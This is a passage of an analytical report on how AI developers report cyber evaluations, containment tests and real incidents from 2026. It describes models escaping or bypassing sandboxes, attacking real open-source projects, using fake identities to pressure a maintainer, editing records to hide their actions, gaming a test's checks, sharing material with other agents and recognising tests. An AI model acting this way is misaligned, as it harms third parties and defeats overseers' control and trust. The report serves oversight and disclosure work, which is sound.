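The ranges in the table come from the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For 350 out of 898, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% range extends about 3.2 points in each direction. The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but the 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from only 161 software projects. If a model tends to succeed or fail on all the tasks from the same project, the true range is wider.

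Some of the 350 successes may not have been legitimate. Only 57% of GPT-5.5's flags came from the assigned flaw. At that rate, 200 of the successes here would remain, and the score would fall to 22% of all tasks, or 32–37% of the possible ones. At GPT-5.4's rate of 83%, 291 would remain, or 32% of all tasks.

A developer could therefore present the same run as 65% or as 22%. Sampling error accounts for only three or four points in either direction. Uncertainty about impossible tasks accounts for nine points, and removing the unintended successes can lower the score by 17. A report that gave only a confidence interval would make the result look much more certain than it is.

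The simplest solution is to publish the counts: 898 tasks, 350 flags, 200 of them through the assigned flaw, and an estimated 539 to 629 possible tasks. Readers can then calculate whichever share they need and see how close a model is to the highest achievable score. If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, no model can legitimately score above 60–70%, so Astra's 42.4% leaves less room for improvement than it seems to.

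### Reporting standards and how well developers meet them

STREAM covers most of these items. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat that a test is relevant to, how the test works and is scored, elicitation, results, baselines, and interpretation. The standard describes a minimum and a full-credit version of each criterion. Some criteria go further than most reports do. For example, developers should say how long their staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

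The standard measures only how well a test is reported, so a careful report of a poor test can score well. It covers question sets about chemical and biological weapons, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. An extension should add separate checklist items for cheating and impossible tasks, which matter more when an agent works for hours with tools than when a model answers questions.

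Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled any differences. They sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong.

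Individual tests scored lower. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. For Claude Opus 4 the best was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry was probably doing worse. But the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. Most of the criteria were already met by at least one of the three reports, so companies could improve a lot just by copying each other.

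A larger review from June 2026 suggests that the problem is widespread. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, developed a reporting framework from 52 papers and interviews, then applied it to about 101,900 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation specified in the framework.

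Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. For results that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for test settings and developers had filled in none. These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, not just safety tests. They also come from shared databases, so a setting that a developer published only in a system card could count as missing.

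The framework also requires every score to be traceable to a specific measurement. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" actually refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-question version, as reported by one testing company.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers, rather than individual results, on 100 indicators ranging from training data to the effects of their products. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

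The fall does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators (Stanford University, 2025). Several became stricter, and four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, were new to the index (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). According to the index, companies tend to disclose that they evaluated capabilities and risks, but their disclosures are weak on methods, reproducibility, outside involvement and overlap between training and test data.

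### The costs of fuller disclosure

Publishing test material can spoil the test. Models may learn the questions in training or, as happened in July, look up the test while taking it. OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper and its code, and many then worked hard to get around the check for the assigned flaw, though OpenAI was not running that check. But a developer can describe a test in detail without giving away the answers. Reed and colleagues argue that outsiders can learn a lot from a single example question, and that publishing just one preserves many of the benefits of keeping the test private.

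Some details could also help attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could turn an agent's partial attempt into a working attack. This is a good reason not to publish full transcripts of cyber tests, but it doesn't justify withholding the time limit or the number of attempts. STREAM recommends showing dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the outside body, but that is better than having only the developer's word.

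Fuller reporting also takes time and money. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often write these reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely, and they offer a three-page template to speed up the work. The developer already has much of what readers need, such as the model version, the safeguards, the limits and the raw counts. Repeating a test costs more. GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per ExploitGym task, so one full run costs about $31,000 and five would cost about $155,000. A large developer can afford that for a test that informs a release decision. Recruiting human experts or finding out which tasks are impossible could take much longer, so a developer could reasonably publish the score and its conditions at release and add those results later.

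## Reporting a containment test or a containment failure

"The model escaped" can describe several kinds of events, which support different conclusions. Four cases from 2026 differ in what the testers had told the model and in what separated it from the internet.

| Case | What the testers told the model | Barrier to the internet | How the model got online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April | To escape and message a researcher | A network limited to a few services | It built an exploit |
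| Anthropic's cyber tests, reported in July | That it had no internet access | None, because of a configuration mistake | It used the open connection |
| AISI's cyber test, reported in August | Which simulated networks to attack | None, by AISI's choice | It used the access it had |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | To attack targets inside the sandbox | A package server that fetched software for it | It exploited a zero-day |

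Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers in Anthropic's cyber tests had told the models they were in a simulation. The models did not need to hack their way out because the connection was open by mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case at Irregular, it stated that the event "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day". Explaining how a model got out, and what it had been told, prevents a lot of confusion. For example, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) described Mythos Preview as going online "without authorisation", although the testers had told it to break out.

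### The Claude Mythos Preview test

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a containment test. An earlier version of the model, already in use inside the company, controlled a secured computer that could reach only a few chosen online services. Another AI model, acting as a user, told it to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test. It developed an exploit that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher, who was in a park at the time.

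Up to that point the model had done what it was supposed to do. But it also posted details of its exploit on several public websites that were hard to find. Nobody had asked it to do this, and Anthropic calls it a "concerning" effort to demonstrate success.

According to a footnote in the card, the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and Mythos Preview showed no ability to access those weights or enter Anthropic's internal systems. These facts belong in the main account, because a reader who misses the footnote could think the model had copied itself onto the internet.

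Eleven pages later, the card has a finding that matters more for judging how the model tends to behave, because the model acted without being told to. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The technique matched the one it used to get out in the instructed test.

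All the severe incidents in the card involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic believes the final version is greatly improved, but says the tendency does not seem to have disappeared completely.

### The AISI incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in late July 2026 that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

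AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent targeted a real open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

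One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, which makes any rate calculated from them less certain.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The unauthorised activity had started on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general monitoring, and that monitoring designed to watch the test in real time could have caught the behaviour sooner.

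AISI stresses that this was "not a case of a model escaping", which is accurate because AISI had opened the connection itself. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of any network sandboxing the most surprising part of the incident. Virtual machines did separate the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out of them. This is weak evidence that the virtual machines would have contained the agents, which already had open internet access and so had little reason to break out.

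In some runs, the prompt also mistakenly prohibited the use of a network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says the mistake does not fully explain the unauthorised actions, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

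The report describes the "overwhelming majority" of the 122 runs as proceeding as intended. 92% did, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If AISI had run Mythos 5 less often, the 92% figure would have been higher even with the same model behaviour.

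AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a different event. The event involved an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging app, but the contest's instructions were to submit results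 publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and made the public submission. Earlier models had hit the same barrier and stopped. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cite it.

Like the ExploitGym agents, this model broke through a technical barrier although nobody had told it to escape. Unlike those agents, it could not follow one of its two conflicting instructions from inside the sandbox. If OpenAI had left out the contest's instructions, the model would have seemed to leave for no reason, and without the Slack instruction, readers could have concluded that it was only doing as it was told.

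After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed "low-severity". In one of these, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. Some readers would consider that more serious, and they can judge for themselves because OpenAI published the example.

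### What a report should contain

A report should start with the boundary the testers intended and explain whether a technical barrier or only an instruction enforced it. AISI authorised its agents to attack only the simulated range, as OpenAI explains, but nothing blocked them from the rest of the internet. The agents acted outside the range without breaking out of their virtual machines. Whether that counts as a containment failure depends on whether one treats the range or the virtual machines as the boundary, so the report should mention both.

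The report should also quote the relevant parts of the prompt. AISI's prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not tell agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim may be false, and a model that believes it may mistake real websites for part of the simulation.

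Developers will often want to add that the model thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation to study this. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A report can include what a model wrote about its beliefs, but those statements do not excuse the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

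The list of safeguards that were off should include those around the model as well as those in it. AISI had switched off the cyber filters and had no monitor that could stop a run when an agent went out of bounds. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

A report needs to describe what a model could reach separately from what it did there. Mythos Preview could reach much of the internet, but Anthropic reports only that it sent an email and posted on some websites. If a report gives only the actions, readers can't tell how much worse the event could have been, and if it gives only the access, they may assume the model used all of it.

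A report needs to give the times of the first unauthorised action, the first alert, and the end of the activity. "Contained within an hour" describes only the last part of AISI's incident, which had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The report also needs to include who noticed, because a developer whose own monitor detected the problem has better evidence that its safeguards work than one that learned of it from a victim.

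The people affected include those an attack reached even though it failed. According to a diagram from AISI's technical paper, which Willison reproduces, a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The maintainers also had to deal with a campaign of deception. In August AISI wrote that its investigation had "not identified any resulting real-world harm". By October, AISI (2026) was writing that "no real-world harm was caused". The August wording is better because it describes what investigators found and allows for harm they missed.

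The report should explain whether the result applies to a product that people use. AISI states that the tested configurations are not commercially available. But Anthropic says that partners with access to Mythos 5 also run it without cyber safeguards, so some organisations outside the company use the model in a similar state. Filters can also block a harmful action without changing how likely the model is to attempt it, so the model's behaviour with the filters off is still relevant to the released version.

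### When no model escapes

Some containment tests find no escapes, and developers tend to report these results in a single sentence. The strength of such a result depends first on the number of runs. If a model escapes in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no escape in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest escape rate that is still plausible, roughly 3/n for large n.

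After five clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. The five other models in AISI's test took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs, but if AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had only about nine, so its true rate could be as high as 28%.

Rare behaviour takes far larger tests to detect. Mythos Preview got around its network restrictions in about one training episode in 10,000. A test of 100 similar episodes would have had only a 1% chance of catching this, and a test would have needed about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance. A developer that ran a million such episodes could expect around 100 bypasses.

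The effort allowed in each run also matters. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report results from AISI's test of 18 escape scenarios. They gave each model five attempts per scenario and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. No model succeeded at the two hardest levels. Within about two months, they tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. The results don't show how much of the change came from the newer model and how much from the larger budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that if no model succeeds at one budget, a vulnerability may still exist.

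Their records also show that "did not escape" can mean different things. GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent had broken it while attempting an attack. Counting these runs as failed escapes is reasonable, since a crash would probably attract attention in real use. But a sandbox has not really passed the test if it crashed under attack or if the model gave up early.

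Developers should also define what counts as an escape attempt. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic later examined eight of the other Mythos 5 runs and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. The model may only have been trying to gain more control inside the sandbox, but readers should know about the guesses when they judge the claim that there were no escape attempts.

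A clean result applies only to the conditions tested. In outside tests, Mythos Preview could escape from sandboxes with known flaws but found no new exploit in a properly configured and patched one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, and it adds that the model's performance in the outside tests was still improving at the token limit. Anthropic also ran a 24-hour check before it allowed staff to use the model as an agent, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says the check had too few long sessions to catch rare failures. Bypass attempts were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when something in its environment was broken, so a test in which everything works will tend to miss them.

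Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic re-examined the July incident. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the models were careful because they knew it was a test, according to XenoSpectrum. When developers report a passed test, they should therefore include any evidence they have about whether the model recognised it as a test.

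Three statements from summer 2026 show how much the wording can vary. In a post on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access to its long-horizon model several weeks earlier. It did not give the number of sessions, define "serious", or say whether the claim covered test runs as well as everyday use by staff. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the week before, and its responders linked the break-in to those models on the day the post appeared. The sentence could still be true of the sessions OpenAI had in mind, but it would have misled most readers.

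On 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that after an initial scan it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests. This statement also lacks a number, but it makes clear that the search was not finished. Anthropic's statement of the same day was the most informative. Anthropic had run automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It also disclosed that models had used various configuration mistakes, though without compromising outside systems. The statement would have been even stronger if it had included the number of transcripts.

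A developer could fit most of what readers need into a few lines: "We told the release version to escape from a fully patched sandbox in 300 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It refused in 20 runs and tried in 280. It never reached the outer network, but it crashed the sandbox in six runs." Only the 280 runs in which the model tried are evidence of its ability to get out, and with no escapes in those runs, a rate of up to 1.1% per attempt is still plausible. To measure the model's tendency to leave without being told, the developer would need a separate test with difficult tasks and no instruction to escape.

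## The first public statement about an incident

When a developer finds that its models have broken into someone else's systems, it has to decide how soon to tell the public. Its investigators will know little at that point, and some of what they believe may be wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a preliminary finding, meaning one released before the investigation was finished. The companies differed in how long they waited and how clearly they separated what they knew from what they guessed.

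### Speaking early or waiting

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July quickly helped another developer find incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company responded by starting a review of its cyber tests on 23 July. It stopped the tests that day, and by the next day it had found three break-ins by its models, the earliest from April. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report of 26 August to go public, those break-ins could have stayed hidden for another five weeks.

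Companies that defend their own networks also used the news. The Cloud Security Alliance published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for security chiefs whose companies run AI agents, on 27 July, after hundreds of them had reviewed it. People clearly wanted the information and acted on it within days, though that doesn't prove that early notice prevented an attack.

Early notice matters most to people whose data or accounts are at risk. On 16 July Hugging Face did not yet know whether the intruder had taken any customer data, so it could not tell which customers to contact. A public notice let all its users replace their access tokens in the meantime. OpenAI's responders could also compare the notice with their own findings four days later.

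The main reason to wait is that early accounts contain mistakes. Anthropic took a week and published exact counts and a detailed account of each incident. It later corrected the page once, on 3 August, to fix the name of the test in OpenAI's incident. But Anthropic had an easier job than OpenAI, since it was reading stored transcripts of tests it had already stopped.

Waiting also gives a software maker time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. On 21 July, while JFrog was still working on a patch, OpenAI described the product only in general terms. It named Artifactory a week later. An organization can therefore usually publish a statement before the flaw is patched, as long as it leaves out the product's name.

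A public notice can warn an attacker who still has access. This is a serious concern for a victim, and Hugging Face published only after it had contained the intrusion. It matters less to a developer whose own models are the attacker, because the developer can stop the runs before publishing the notice.

A developer should announce an incident within a day or two of learning that its models were responsible, even if it can say very little. It can wait much longer before explaining why the models did it.

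### Whom to tell first

The developer should first tell the organisations its models have broken into, then the makers of any flawed software, then the authorities, and then the public. The affected organisations come first because their passwords and keys may still work for anyone who finds them. Software makers need to start on a patch before others learn of the flaw. Authorities can warn others, and the developer may have to report to them within days. These steps can happen within hours of each other, and none of them should wait for a complete account of the incident.

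Aviation has a similar rule. *Annex 13* (2024) is the international standard for investigating air accidents, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It requires the country where an accident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. The notifying country must send the notice with as little delay as possible, even if information is missing.

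OpenAI mostly followed this order. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, before it knew that its own models were behind the intrusion, and went public the next day. By then it had also told JFrog about the zero-day.

Tom's Hardware put the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face at ten days. It was nine, from 11 to 20 July, and for nearly all of that time OpenAI had not realised what its models had done. Better monitoring could therefore have shortened the gap by more than a week, while faster notification would have shortened it by hours at most.

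Anthropic was slower to tell the affected organisations. It identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July, without explaining the delay. In the most serious incident, its model had extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data, and the affected company would surely have wanted to know before the weekend.

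Sometimes a developer can't reach everyone affected. Anthropic had not managed to contact the third organisation by 30 July, and it published without naming any of the organisations. In another incident, a model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic told the registry's team and described what happened to one of the systems, owned by a security company. It did not say whether it had traced the owners of the other 14.

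The US National Transportation Safety Board suggests in *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) that an airline regularly publish how many families it has reached, for example 24 of 120 and then 52 an hour later. Anthropic did something similar when it wrote that it had reached two organisations and was still trying to reach the third.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in its first statement whether it had told an authority. Hugging Face said it had gone to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said on 21 July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, now that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there had been "no malicious intent".

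### The three statements compared

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | An AI agent system had reached internal datasets and credentials | OpenAI's own models had done it during a cyber test, after using a zero-day to get online | Three incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs, with the model and outcome for each |
| Unknown | Which model the agents used, and whether partner or customer data was affected | Nothing specific | Whether newer models really behave better |
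| Under way | Damage assessment, replacement of credentials, outside forensic work | Joint investigation, work on a patch, tighter controls | Irregular's own investigation, clean-up with two organisations, talks with METR about a review |
| Affected parties told first | Not individually | Hugging Face, one day earlier | Two of three organisations, three days earlier |

Hugging Face was the most open about what it did not know. It said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models and datasets on its site, so there could still be tampering that nobody had found. For the software packages it publishes, it made the stronger claim that it had checked them and they were "verified clean".

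The first public statement was less careful about the attacker. According to the statement, it was not known whether the agents ran on "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". (A jailbroken model is one tricked into ignoring its safeguards.) Both guesses were wrong, because a developer was running the models itself with its filters off. "We do not know which model it was" would have been accurate, and listing two possibilities made a test accident harder to imagine.

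Hugging Face also left out the exact dates of the intrusion, so the users it asked to review recent account activity had to guess how far back to look. On 21 July, OpenAI didn't give the dates either.

OpenAI published preliminary findings one day after linking its models to the intrusion, and said it did so partly "to help defenders understand what happened". It gave a fairly full account of the route the models took, but listed no open questions and promised more details only once its investigation was complete. It was also early to name a "primary lesson", though the one OpenAI chose, that safety and security must keep pace with capabilities, may well be right.

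OpenAI had not published a list of open questions, and other people soon wrote their own. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on 24 July that John Schulman, a co-founder who has left OpenAI, wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models colluded. Penligent, a security company, listed eight things it believed OpenAI had not disclosed, including the task the models had been given, although OpenAI had named the test. If OpenAI had published its own list, readers could have seen which questions it had already answered and which it was working on.

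OpenAI told Forlini that it would publish a technical report but did not say when. By 28 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the incident, and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). On 29 July, OpenAI promised its report "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic's statement was by far the most detailed. It was also the only one to set a deadline, promising a lightly redacted transcript within a week. The best parts of the statement give the evidence for its claims. For example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, and that this was visible in the model's written reasoning.

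But Anthropic also drew more conclusions than the other two companies. It blamed the incidents more on operational mistakes and on the harness, the software that runs the model in a test, than on the models' alignment. It published this judgment before METR had reviewed the transcripts. It also rightly warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison between models, but it should have applied that warning to its own conclusion, which cited the newest model's better behaviour as grounds for "cautious optimism".

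### How aviation separates facts from causes

Aviation investigators publish the facts of an accident well before its causes. Under Annex 13, the investigating country must send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days of an accident. If the information directly affects safety, it must send the report as soon as the information is available. The final report, which covers causes, should come out within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

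The investigating country must send its preliminary report to other governments within 30 days, but ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it may keep the report confidential. Annex 13 still recommends releasing established facts and news of progress for at least the first year. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says investigators should publish a written report within 30 days when an accident draws heightened public attention.

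In the United States, according to the NTSB's *Media Resources* page, the preliminary report comes out roughly a month after an accident and the final report one to two years after. The preliminary report contains facts collected at the scene, without analysis or a "probable cause", the NTSB's term for its official finding. The NTSB asks journalists not to use those facts to speculate about the cause, because they are only part of the evidence it will collect. It can issue urgent safety recommendations at any time, including before it reaches an official finding.

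The NTSB also identifies the sources of its facts. The aviation magazine Vertical wrote that the agency's preliminary report on a helicopter that crashed into New York's East River in 2018 gave the sequence of events "as described by the pilot" in an interview. Readers could see that this was one person's account, which investigators might revise.

Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation must also follow rules about what they tell the media. An airline may give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection but may not claim that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance problems, because that is for the investigators to decide. A manufacturer may not describe how its equipment performed during the accident or say that the equipment played no harmful part. The NTSB tells airports not to describe the emergency response as "excellent" or "fast".

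OpenAI and Anthropic would both have broken these rules. OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused", which characterises its product's performance during the incident. Anthropic judged that its incidents were mainly operational failures, which comes close to insisting that its product was not at fault. It also wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but described no test that showed this.

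The NTSB can ask companies to stay quiet because it will publish the facts itself. No public body had that job for AI incidents in July 2026, so the public would have learned much less if OpenAI had stayed quiet. A month is also far too long to wait when an agent has stolen working passwords. Developers should separate facts from causes as the NTSB does, but they should publish the facts themselves and do it sooner.

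An organisation that keeps to the facts can still be misreported. Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct* criticised NBC for a headline that the NTSB "says" a mechanical malfunction had contributed to the crash of the racing driver Dale Earnhardt Jr.'s plane. The NTSB's preliminary report had made no such finding. AI developers were misreported in a similar way in July. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had said its models "broke out" of a test environment, although Anthropic had written that they used an open connection. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed "rogue" to OpenAI, which had not used the word in its statement. A developer can't control the headlines, but it can at least leave out guesses of its own that might end up in them.

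### Filing early and amending under US securities rules

US securities rules require companies to report sooner than aviation investigators do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. It files this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events.

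A company rarely knows all of this within four days, and the rule allows for that. The Art of Service's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* explains that the first filing must identify any required information that is missing. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company must then file an amendment within four business days after it determines that information or the information becomes available. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the rule, describes how River Financial Corp filed its first report of an incident on 25 June 2026 and then filed three amendments.

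The same guide gives an example of careful conditional wording. In 2026, Upbound Group voluntarily disclosed incidents that it considered "not material" based on the facts it had, and committed to reassess them if those facts changed.

Five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April to rescind the rule (Item 1.05) or narrow it significantly, and to add legal protection for forward-looking disclosures about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The concern behind the request for protection is reasonable, since a company that expects to be sued over an honest early estimate has a reason not to publish one.

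The rule is a poor model for deciding which AI incidents to disclose, because it depends on what matters to the company's investors. A break-in that badly hurts a small outside organisation might not matter to them. The rule's requirement that companies list missing information and supply it later is much more useful. Under such a requirement, OpenAI would have had to write on 21 July that it could not yet give the dates of the intrusion or the full list of services its models had used. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, but did not say when it had learned this. A four-day deadline for updates would have made any delay visible.

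### What a preliminary statement should contain

Taken together, these rules and the three July statements suggest what a developer should include:

- a label that marks the findings as preliminary, and the date and time up to which they are current;
- what happened, with dates, and where each fact comes from;
- whether the activity has stopped, and how the developer knows;
- what affected people should do, and how far back they should check their own records;
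- whom the developer has told, and how many affected parties it has not reached;
- what investigators don't know and what they have not examined;
- any explanation of the cause, separate from the facts, with a level of confidence and the reason for it;
- the date of the next update, and where it will appear.

None of the three July statements had all of these. They most often left out the date of the next update, which is one of the easiest items to supply. Without that date, readers can't tell whether a company that has gone quiet is still working on the incident or has stopped.

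Listing what is still unknown makes later corrections less embarrassing. New information looks like progress if it fills a gap the company had already announced, but it can look like a retraction if the first statement seemed complete. This is a reason to include the list even if the company's lawyers prefer a shorter statement because the company may have to correct each extra detail.

### Rewriting OpenAI's "hyperfocused" sentence

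On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It added that they went to "extreme lengths" to achieve "a rather narrow testing goal". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated "hyperfocused" and "extreme lengths" the same day.

The sentence combines facts about what the models did with a theory about why they did it. These claims were not equally well supported:

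| Claim | Type | Basis on 21 July | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models were taking ExploitGym | Observation | OpenAI's records of its own tests | "were taking" |
| The models searched Hugging Face for solutions | Observation | Records of what the agents did | "searched" |
| OpenAI's models were behind the intrusion | Inference | Both companies had found the same credentials, server name and outside account | "we are confident" |
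| The models' only aim was to solve the test | Inference | Their actions were consistent with it | "probably" |

The word "hyperfocused" makes the last claim sound like an observation, though it describes a state of mind, which investigators can't read from a server log. They can read what a model wrote while it worked, but OpenAI did not say how many transcripts its staff had read or what was in them. "All evidence" also suggests that, one day after linking its models to the intrusion, the company had already collected and examined everything.

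A week later, OpenAI wrote that its review was still finding accounts that the models had used on other services. OpenAI first mentioned an outside assessment of the models' behaviour on 29 July.

OpenAI also left out that its responders had already disabled, in the first hours of 20 July, 311 storage areas on the package server that agents were using as a message board. This was relevant to the explanation because an agent that leaves useful material for other agents is arguably doing more than pursuing its own "narrow" goal. Including it would also have begun to answer the questions about collusion.

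Assuming that its staff had read only some of the transcripts, OpenAI could have written something like this:

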